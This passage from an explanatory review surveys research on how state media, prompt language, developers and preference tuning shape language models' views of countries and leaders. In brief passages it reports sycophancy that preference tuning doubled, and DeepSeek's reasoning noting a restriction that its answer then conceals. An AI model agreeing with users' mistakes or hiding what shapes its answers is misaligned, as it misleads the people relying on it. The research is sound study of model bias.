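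The comparison texts matter because Llama 2 had seen so little Chinese in training that almost any Chinese text might have moved it towards views common in China. The general web pages did this to some extent, making its answers more favourable. The scripts can't explain that part of the shift, because the researchers had removed pages that resembled the state articles. But scripted news had a larger effect, so the wording or content of the scripts must have added something.

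News might also have a stronger effect than other pages because it contains more about governments. The second set of articles was matched by topic to address this, and scripted news had a larger effect than those articles too. But the topics were broad, such as local politics or business and finance, so the scripted articles may still have contained more about top leaders.

Both sets of news came from state-controlled newspapers, so the difference between them shows only what direct scripting adds to ordinary control. It probably understates the effect of state control as a whole. Measuring the whole effect would require independent Chinese-language news about the same events.

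The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, but it carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean. The researchers attribute this to tokens these languages share with Chinese. English answers changed less, and answers about other countries changed much less than those about China. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. The effect was weaker when the instruction training used Chinese instead of English, so later training can partly offset what a model picks up from such text.

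One of the journal's referees objected that the experiment was unlike real training, in which propaganda is a small part of a huge and varied corpus that also contains criticism. Waight and colleagues replied that the state's share is not small for political subjects, as study 1 showed, but conceded that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training. They also acknowledged that models tend to be more influenced by text they have seen recently, and the added Chinese text came at the end of pretraining. The study is good experimental evidence that the content of news can change country valence, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

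### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model's answers in Chinese draw mostly on Chinese text, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Study 4 tested GPT-3.5 with the same questions in both languages. Nine assistants compared the answers, translated into one language, and picked the more favourable one without knowing which was which. They picked the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries.

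With language models as judges, the researchers extended the test to four models. Larger models showed a larger gap:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

Each company's models had a judge from the same company, which could have biased the scores, but correcting them with human judgements made little difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. This is consistent with an influence from Chinese media, which may portray those governments more favourably than English-language media do.

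Study 5 used real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, instead of questions written by the researchers. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations open with a prompt about Chinese politics. In their sample, about half of those prompts asked for a text such as a school essay, so the slant can also reach people who read these texts without using a chatbot themselves.

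Studies 4 and 5 use the same model and change only the language, so they show that language affects the answer. They don't show why, because the training text in the two languages differs in many ways besides state control.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In Study 6, the researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They selected 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that text in the language comes mainly from one country. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

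The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the one more favourable to its government, institutions and leaders. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that this happened with Claude 3 Sonnet 75% of the time for countries in the worst press-freedom category and 54% of the time for those in the best.

Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages to test whether models are simply more positive in some languages. Press freedom mostly didn't predict how favourable the answers were, although answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The main result also held with other measures of press freedom, and nearly always when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

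This evidence is correlational, and the countries at the two ends of the scale differ in much more than their press. The best category contains Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, and the worst contains India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. A free press may also make answers less favourable because it publishes more criticism. In some models, answers in the languages of the freest countries were less favourable than answers in English.

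The models in these studies were old by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated three studies on newer ones. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable the answers tended to be in the national language compared with English. The correlation was −0.89, so press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Every newer model the team tested was also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models reproduced far more of the memorised phrases. However, anything that varies closely with press freedom could produce the same correlation across countries.

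### One war in 112 languages

A model's judgment of a dispute between other countries can also depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested this in September with the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and it ranges from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (entirely pro-Russian).

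| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in some than in others. Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these averages with public and government attitudes to the war. In countries with more Russia-leaning scores, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and governments tended to support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183) and give it less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

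Chupilkin suggests that competing wartime messages may have entered the training text, but did not examine that text. The scores for individual languages give this idea only mixed support. Russia has spent heavily on its message, yet the score for Russian is only about 3 points more Russia-leaning than the average country's score of −47.9. One reason may be that many people outside Russia, including opponents of the war, also write in Russian.

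Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic, had the most Russia-leaning score of any language, and the country ranked as the most Russia-leaning, at −38.3. Its other official language is French. If the country's score is the average of the two, the French score must be about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. In that case, the ranking comes entirely from Sango, which has very little text online. A model that understands a language poorly may give middling ratings to every statement, which would also bring the score closer to zero. Some of the apparent sympathy for Russia in small languages could therefore come from the model's poor grasp of them. This is less of a problem for the comparison with aid, because most donors are rich countries with well-documented languages.

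Questions about death tolls have an advantage over questions of opinion, because if a model gives different figures for the same attack in two languages, at least one is wrong. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) used such questions in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*. According to Chupilkin, they compared prompts in Arabic with those in Hebrew, and prompts in Turkish with those in Kurdish. A gap between languages doesn't show whether the error came from a government's statements, from journalists who relied on them or from some other text.

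### The language or the developer?

A model's country of origin can also affect its answers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. The test was indirect. They asked each model only for a description, then had the same model rate, in a separate conversation, how positive that description was.

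The models' ratings of people varied with both the language used and the developer's region. In Chinese, models rated people with pro-China positions more favourably and China's critics less favourably than they did in other languages. In Russian, they were more critical of the West. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups particularly well.

Buyl and colleagues found the largest differences when they varied the developer and the language together. American models' answers in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models' answers in Chinese. The Chinese models' answers were more favorable mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both factors changed at once, this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

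Separating the effect of a model's developer from the effect of the prompt's language requires holding one of them fixed. Waight and colleagues held the developer fixed by asking one model the same question in two languages. They also held the language fixed by comparing different models within each language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts in both English and Chinese, a gap too consistent for the prompt's language to explain.

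But even this second comparison doesn't isolate post-training, because DeepSeek may have used a different mix of training text and developers in China work under different rules. Buyl and colleagues had the same difficulty and did not try to identify causes. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so its training data may include a larger share of Russian text than Claude's.

Models from the same country also differ. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty. Baidu's model rated advocates of central planning more highly than other Chinese models did, and Alibaba's favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Within each country, the models answered in the same language and probably shared much of their training text, so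 their developers' choices presumably explain much of the difference.

### Could ordinary opinion explain the differences?

People who share a language often share views. Swedes may write more favourably about Ukraine than people in many other countries, and a model trained on their posts would sound different in Swedish even if no state controlled its press. Several of Chupilkin's results fit this explanation. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland had the most pro-Ukrainian scores apart from Ukraine itself. None of the four is known for a state-controlled press, and Moscow dominated all of them within living memory.

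Another plausible explanation for the 37-country result is that people in countries with a controlled press genuinely approve of their governments and say so online. Asking about the United States and China doesn't rule this out, because people can approve of their own government without feeling the same about others. Surveys of public approval could help, but people who live under censorship may not tell a pollster what they think.

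Study 3 is the best evidence that ordinary opinion doesn't fully explain the gap between Chinese and English answers, because scripted news changed Llama 2 more than the other Chinese texts did. But the general web pages also had an effect, so some of the gap would probably remain without the scripts. The state influences even that remainder, because China's censors remove criticism from the internet and people form their opinions partly from the news they are allowed to see.

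Waight and colleagues also tested childhood vaccine schedules, a subject on which opinion should matter much less. They asked models, in the main languages of more than 59 countries, when children should get each dose. The most common answer in any language was the American schedule. For countries with a different schedule, the models were more likely to give the correct timing if most speakers of the language lived there. A country's institutions can shape a model's answers through text in the country's language, whether or not that text persuades anyone. But health authorities aren't news media, so this result supports only the part of the argument about language.

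### A controlled press and an absent one

A state that controls its press fills the country's own language with favourable reports and removes unfavourable ones, whereas neglect by foreign media leaves a model with little text about a country, much of it about wars and disasters. The state also tends to keep its reports free to read, and the 136-country dataset showed that the state's share of the text can be considerable in languages with little from other sources.

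In Study 3, all three versions of Llama 2 got the same number of examples, and only the content differed. The result therefore can't show whether a model is less favourable to a country that newspapers rarely mention, or names that country less often.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. International news agencies meet the first two conditions because their reports are widely reprinted, but they don't meet the third when they write in English. Agency reports might therefore have more influence on what a model says about a country that few other people write about, but the six studies did not test this.

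Some countries, such as Turkmenistan, have both a state-controlled press and little foreign coverage. Foreign newspapers seldom write about Turkmenistan except for its dictatorship or its gas. The 37-country study measures how much more favorable a model's answers are in Turkmen than in English, but neither language provides a neutral baseline. The Turkmen answers may be too favorable, or the English ones may be too harsh or based on too little information, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

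## Does preference tuning correct or amplify what models learned about countries?

Preference tuning can correct a gap between countries, amplify it or leave it alone, depending on which answers the judges reward. The few tests that compare base models with their tuned versions disagree. Tuning changed little in the probabilities that models assigned to sentences about countries, but it changed their answers to questions a good deal, often in directions that news coverage doesn't explain. None of the tests measured how much news about each country the models had trained on. Most used models that companies had already released, so they can't show which part of post-training caused the changes.

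### How the training objective treats an existing gap

In preference tuning, a model should learn to write answers that score well without drifting too far from the model it started as. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two models' answers move apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that counts against the reward. For a prompt $x$, the exact solution is

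$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation has the same solution if its assumptions about how people choose between answers hold.

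Suppose that a user asks for a country worth visiting, and the reference model names country A 60% of the time and country B 40% of the time. The table shows what four kinds of judge would do to that gap:

| What the judges reward | Advantage in reward | A after tuning | B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally | None | 60% | 40% |
| The more typical answer | 0.41β for A | 69% | 31% |
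| B slightly more | 0.41β for B | 50% | 50% |
| B much more | β for B | 36% | 64% |

When A and B receive equal rewards, tuning multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them don't change. If the judges have no preference between A and B, the model therefore keeps whatever preference it learned earlier instead of becoming neutral.

In the second row, the reward for each answer is β times the logarithm of its reference probability. The multiplier then equals the reference probability, so tuning squares it, turning 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.4 into 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. Real judges may behave a little like this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rank answers systematically favour familiar text. If a country feels familiar because it is often in the news, such judges would amplify its lead without having any opinion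 about it.

Tuning can also exaggerate the judges' own preferences. Suppose a reference model names A and B equally often, and 60% of judges prefer A. Under the usual model of how such votes translate into rewards, the tuned model's odds of naming A are the judges' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the tuned model names A 98% of the time.

A large β has the opposite problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the reference model carries that model's bias into the tuned model. If the reference model names A 80% of the time and 60% of judges prefer B, the tuned model still names A 73% of the time when β is 1, but only 6% of the time when β is 0.1. The same preferences can therefore leave a gap almost intact or reverse it, depending on β, a technical setting unrelated to countries.

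This solution describes ideal training on prompts that the judges saw. Preference data may contain few prompts that compare countries. If so, the formula can't predict how the model will respond to such prompts, because that depends on how far training on other subjects carries over.

### Agreement with American opinion

Ryan and colleagues ran an early before-and-after test in 2024, comparing base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with chat models built on them. They used 245 international survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. One asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and 16% of respondents in the United States called it unacceptable, compared with 86% in Jordan. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. They then subtracted the model's agreement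 with each of the other countries from its agreement with the United States.

| Compared with | US lead, Llama 2 base | US lead, Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

All the base models' answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans', while the answers of all the chat models built on them agreed more with Americans'. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, didn't change significantly.

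This tests whose opinions a model shares, which is different from country valence. A model could agree with Americans about alcohol and still describe Jordan favorably. The Nigerian result may also simply reflect the base model's trouble with the survey format. A base model that can barely follow the format will spread its probability over the options and so agree about equally with respondents from every country. Some of the American lead may have appeared only because tuning taught the models to answer survey questions.

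Preference tuning may not be the main cause either. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of its two tuning stages. But they also tested Yi, a Chinese model whose developer had applied only supervised fine-tuning. It too moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion. Supervised fine-tuning also accounted for most of the change in accuracy in another of their tests, a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. It raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones.

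### Which countries reward models prefer

In the same study, Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model directly to see how favourably it rated different countries. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag or the worst food. They turned each question into a sentence with a blank, filled the blank with each of 181 countries, and had the model score the results. They then ranked the countries by score, reversing the order for unflattering questions so that a high rank always meant a favourable rating.

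The reward model ranked the United States second, behind Morocco, and ranked the Central African Republic, Turkmenistan and North Korea among the lowest. For the 21 countries that also appeared in Gallup polls of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll.

This close match doesn't show that the reward model learned specifically American views. Gallup's list runs from Canada and Britain at the top to Afghanistan and North Korea at the bottom, and people in many countries would probably rank them similarly. A poll from another country would have been a useful comparison. Starling's preference data came from GPT-4, so any American preferences in it reached the reward model through another language model.

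The full ranking doesn't follow news coverage in any simple way either. Botswana and Senegal were in the top ten, well ahead of Germany and France, which get far more coverage. The tone of coverage might explain some of the lowest rankings, since Somalia, South Sudan and Afghanistan are mostly in the news because of war. But GPT-4 and people on Reddit could both have learned about those wars from other sources.

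Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had passed its preferences on. They ranked the countries again by how well each language model predicted the completed sentences. Surprisingly, the language model tuned with Starling's rewards ranked countries much like its Mistral base, and its ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's. The researchers conclude that if questions about countries don't come up during preference tuning, the rewards don't steer the model on them. This fits the formula, because if the model never earns a reward for praising Canada, nothing in the tuning pushes it to rate Canada differently.

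A reward model's preferences may also start in pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested what carries over. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models already differed in the same way.

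They then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 preference pairs, the Llama and Gemma models ended up close together, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A separate pair of reward models, which another team had trained on over 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves more of the base model, still showed a clear gap.

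Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with country names. If the result were the same, pretraining text would influence a tuned model through both the reference model and the rewards. The tone of news coverage could then affect a chat model even when the people who ranked the answers had no opinion of the country.

Audits of reward models for other stereotypes have found biases in both directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly even preferred an irrelevant answer to a coherent stereotypical one. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) includes results by nationality for one reward model on questions designed to catch stereotypes. That model scored the correct answer highest on 50% of questions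 about British people, 44% about Africans, 43% about Americans and 38% about Nigerians. Its accuracy was therefore not highest for Americans, although they get the most coverage.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent found a much larger change. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from seven companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their 79 short stories described 13 types of dispute, from airspace incursions to trade sanctions, and they put every pair of eight countries in both roles. Their main analysis included only the 31 stories for which the preferred country usually flipped when they asked which side had acted *less* justifiably. A looser rule kept 75 of the 79 stories and did not change the direction of the results.

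The table shows how strongly five of the models favoured China in English, in log-odds, where 0 means no preference:

| Model and developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu, China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan, China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI, China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral (Mistral AI, France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

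The two American models, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, also moved against China, by about 0.7 to 0.8, and ended near −1. All the base models except GLM 4's were fairly close to neutral.

Qwen's odds of favouring China rose about 21-fold ($e^{3.06}$), from slightly below even in the base model to 18 to 1. The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, which mistakes the final odds for the size of the change. Qwen favoured China most against Japan and the United States, at over +4, and least against Indonesia, at +0.78. It favoured China about as much on procedural disputes over trade and borders as on sensitive ones such as sovereignty.

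Post-training replaced Qwen's near-neutral position with a new preference. News coverage probably doesn't explain this change. The United States appears far more often than China in English-language news, and Qwen's base model, which was trained mostly on Chinese text, showed no clear preference for China on the same test.

### How far the pattern goes beyond Qwen

Bladon and Bent observe that six of the seven models, all except Yi, moved towards their maker's side. With only seven companies, that could easily be luck. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p = 0.032.

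The second figure depends on GLM 4 and Mistral, whose base versions gave the least reliable results. Without those two models, the same test on the published changes gives a p-value of about 0.17.

"The maker's side" also overstates the shift in the Western models, which only moved against China. Mistral, the one French model, ended up disfavouring France in English (−1.46) but favouring it in French (+0.45). Bladon and Bent present the +0.45 as the only positive score for France after post-training, but their table lists positive scores for France in French for five other models, including +0.57 for Gemma. Models may favour France more in French, whoever built them.

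The results in Chinese contain a similar hint. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more when the stories were in Chinese, but so did all seven base models, by 0.06 to 0.81. On average, Chinese had a slightly larger effect on the chat models than on the base models, but the difference of 0.20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The base models' shift is small but consistent, and it probably came from pretraining. This fits the experiments by Waight and colleagues, in which Chinese news text made a model more favourable to China. However, Anthropic's Claude translated the stories into the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and that style could itself favour China.

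Qwen still showed some of its preference when instructed to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its score on the question of who had acted more justifiably fell from +3.09 to +1.37, and its score on the reversed question went from −3.11 to −1.99. The preference also appeared with invented countries. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, whose name sounds English. Mistral most favoured Bretherland. The training data can't have included news about these places, so at least part of the preference must depend on how a name sounds instead of on facts about a country.

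The models' behavior in ordinary use is less clear. When asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Qwen chose China and its opponents about equally often. It tended to pick whichever country was listed second and then justify that choice. Its probabilities at the moment of answering still leaned towards China, but only by +0.84. GLM 4, a Chinese company's model, moved from −0.10 to −2.47 after writing out its reasons, which is a strong lean against China.

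### Why one study found a change and the other didn't

Ryan and colleagues found that tuned models keep their base models' ranking of countries, while Bladon and Bent found that preferences between countries come from post-training. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

Ryan's ranking depends on how well a model predicts a sentence such as "{country} has the best flag". A model may predict that sentence better for Canada than for Kyrgyzstan only because it has seen "Canada" far more often. Reversing the ranks for unflattering questions, as the researchers did with the reward model, would cancel much of this effect but not all of it, because 323 of the questions were flattering and only 231 were not. If a model's opinions of countries are weak, the remaining effect of frequency could still determine much of the ranking. Tuning hardly changes how often a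 model has seen each country's name, so such a ranking would stay the same even if the model's opinions shifted.

The forced choice has the opposite weakness. To show a preference, a base model has to understand the story, compare the two countries' conduct and give the result as the letter A or B. It may place 99% of its probability on those letters and still choose between them almost at random, because it hasn't yet been trained to answer this way. Post-training teaches that skill, so a preference the base model already had would look new. Bladon and Bent find this explanation least plausible for Qwen, because a preference as strong as Qwen's would have had to barely affect the base model's answers.

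Another study suggests how both results could be partly right. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave models 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They asked each one 30 times in the same words and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased if it gave one answer more than 65% of the time, and called the bias deep if the same answer also tended to return after the rewording. The researchers followed OLMo 3 7B through its training:

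| Stage | Deep bias | Bias that depends on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of requests | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep bias was in place before post-training began, but bias that depends on wording grew almost fivefold. After supervised fine-tuning, 62% of the most persistent answers matched the base model's top answer, compared with 21% of the least persistent.

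The study isn't about countries, but its squaring example suggests that if a base model names the United States somewhat more often than other countries, the tuned model may name it nearly every time. If a user phrases the request differently, another country might take its place.

The preferences Bladon and Bent found don't seem to depend much on wording. Qwen's and Mistral's preferences kept the same direction under three other phrasings of the question, although their size varied by about 30%. But under every phrasing, the models still judged the same stories and chose a letter. A harder test would put the same countries into quite different tasks, as Vo and colleagues did with butterflies.

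### Following one model through each stage

Bladon and Bent couldn't tell whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or safety training had caused the changes, because the companies don't release enough detail. They suggest using OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model from every stage.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, have now done something close to this for stereotypes. They showed OLMo 2 pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, one repeating a stereotype and the other contradicting it. A typical pair might describe Italians as lazy or as diligent. The score is the share of pairs for which the model finds the stereotype more likely. For the 216 pairs about nationality, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored as follows:

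| Stage | Stereotype more likely |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 38% |
| End of pretraining | 53% |
| After a final round of higher-quality text | 55% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 56% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 57% |

Tuning didn't correct these stereotypes and may have added slightly to them. The rise from 53% to 58% comes from only ten pairs, and the score had moved between 48% and 55% from one copy to the next during the second half of pretraining. Still, every tuned copy scored above every copy from pretraining, so the small increase may be real.

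The model in the first row has learned nothing, so it should score 50% if the pairs are well matched. It scored 38%, so differences in sentence length or in the words themselves must favour one side. The changes between stages are therefore more informative than whether a score is above or below 50%.

Yahia and colleagues also measured how often, relative to chance, a group's name appeared within 40 words of the stereotype in the training text, and compared this with the same measure for the stereotype's opposite. Where the text linked the group more closely with the stereotype, the model tended to favour the stereotype too. This correlation appeared very early in pretraining and lasted through all the later stages. It links the stereotypes a tuned model favours to its training text, although the count covers all kinds of web text, not just news.

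In a further experiment, on stereotypes about gender, race and profession, they copied internal states between base and tuned versions of the same models. First they scrambled the word for the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Restoring the original internal state at certain points brought the preference back. In the tuned model, a state from the base model restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own state did, and vice versa. Tuning seems to have left the mechanism behind these stereotypes mostly unchanged.

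All of this evidence is indirect because it measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence. It agrees with Ryan's perplexity rankings, but neither result reveals much about how the model would answer a user's question. Running Bladon and Bent's forced choice at each training stage, on the same copies of OLMo, would test this more directly.

### Experiments that vary the preference data

Released models differ in many ways at once, so the best evidence of what tuning causes comes from researchers who tune models themselves. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers to American survey questions. In one set of runs, they varied the share of answers that matched the majority view of Democrats rather than Republicans, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Other runs used groups that differed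 in education or religion.

On questions covered in training, every combination of methods exaggerated the imbalance. A model trained on a 70% majority for one group sided with that group more than 70% of the time. Runs that ended in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, exaggerated it least. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers came close to the proportions in the data. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

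The researchers then tried to undo a preference they had trained into the model earlier. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture made the model neutral, whatever its initial preference. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the model's preference nearly unchanged, as the formula predicts for equal rewards. Removing a strong preference with this method required a clear majority of answers to come from the opposing group. In some runs that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance.

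If the same is true of countries, a company that collected balanced preference data would preserve its model's existing gap. To close the gap, it would have to over-represent favourable answers about neglected countries. But Liu and colleagues instilled the preferences through a short round of fine-tuning, and preferences learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text may be harder to shift. American party politics is also an unusually clear-cut subject, with two camps and known answers.

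Tuning can change a preference even when the training data never mention the subject. Two studies of OLMo 3 show how this might happen. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through two versions of the model. The preference jumped during direct preference optimisation in the version for ordinary chat, but never appeared in the version for long reasoning, which went through the same stages. The two versions used different preference data, one comparing answers to users and the other comparing the quality of reasoning, so the method alone can't have caused the jump.

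The other study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), measured how often the model goes along with a user's mistaken opinion. The rate more than doubled after preference tuning. Much of the preference data paired a preferred answer from a large Qwen model with a rejected answer from a very small one, and nobody had chosen those answers for being agreeable.

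Something similar could happen with countries. An American research institute built OLMo 3, but many of the answers it was trained to prefer came from Alibaba's Qwen. If Qwen favours China and its ordinary writing shows faint signs of this, OLMo 3 might have picked up some of that bias along with the writing style. Liu and colleagues found that political preferences passed from one model to another in this way, even when the training examples contained no opinion questions. A model's view of a country could then come from the post-training of another company's model, rather than from the news in its own training data or its developer's choices.

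## Does tuning remove bias about countries or only hide it?

A chatbot will often decline to say which country has the most honest people. But if a user wants a short story about a corrupt mayor, the chatbot has to set it somewhere, and it may choose some countries much more often than others. Post-training can cause this unintentionally. Judges are likely to see the honesty question as a test of fairness and reward an answer that refuses to generalise, but they will judge the story mostly on how well it reads. If they don't care where it is set, the model will probably keep choosing the same countries as before. The same could happen when a user asks it to recommend a supplier or a city for a new office.

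If a tuned model treats countries equally when asked about them directly but favors some when choosing between them, that doesn't prove tuning hid a bias, because tuning could have created the unequal choices. To rule that out, researchers need to run both kinds of test on the base model too. Bladon and Bent did test base models, but only with forced choices. Other researchers looking for hidden preferences between countries have mostly tested only tuned models.

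### What tests of race and dialect found

The best evidence that direct and indirect tests of bias disagree concerns social groups, so it applies to countries only by analogy. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, gave eight tuned models a version of the Implicit Association Test. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked directly still linked words in stereotyped ways across race, gender, religion and health. They also made some biased decisions, such as matching job candidates to roles by the ethnic origin of their names. These results don't show whether tuning caused the disagreement between direct and indirect tests.

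An older study of dialect comes closer to showing that tuning hides bias. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in Standard American English and tested what the models inferred about the writer. The models linked African American English with worse character traits and less prestigious jobs, although the prompts never mentioned race. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but didn't reduce the prejudice against the dialect.

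Those models are now several years old, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for countries. The closest is Bladon and Bent's test with invented country names. But Qwen's preference for China was just as visible when the test named real countries, so tuning hadn't hidden it.

### How models rate world leaders

In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues directly asked models from OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on several policy areas. In the March 2025 test, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Three also rated Xi Jinping negatively, but DeepSeek rated him favourably on domestic policy and international relations and slightly below neutral on human rights.

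The models didn't consistently favour their home countries. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher than the other models did, and higher still in Chinese, but it rated Macron above Xi and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the others did.

Chang and colleagues describe a conflict between data bias, which a model picks up from its training text, and guardrails, the rules and constraints that developers add. They suggest that DeepSeek's low rating of Xi on human rights reflects Western reporting. The scores can't show whether guardrails caused its higher ratings of him. Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China just by training it on scripted news, so favourable text could have the same effect as a rule.

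DeepSeek's written reasoning is better evidence of a guardrail. Before rating Xi, the model wrote that it must acknowledge his role in China's development while avoiding commentary on domestic policies. Its answer then expressed firm support for his leadership without mentioning the restriction. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it gave an answer, but this text shows that the model associated the subject with a limit on what it could say.

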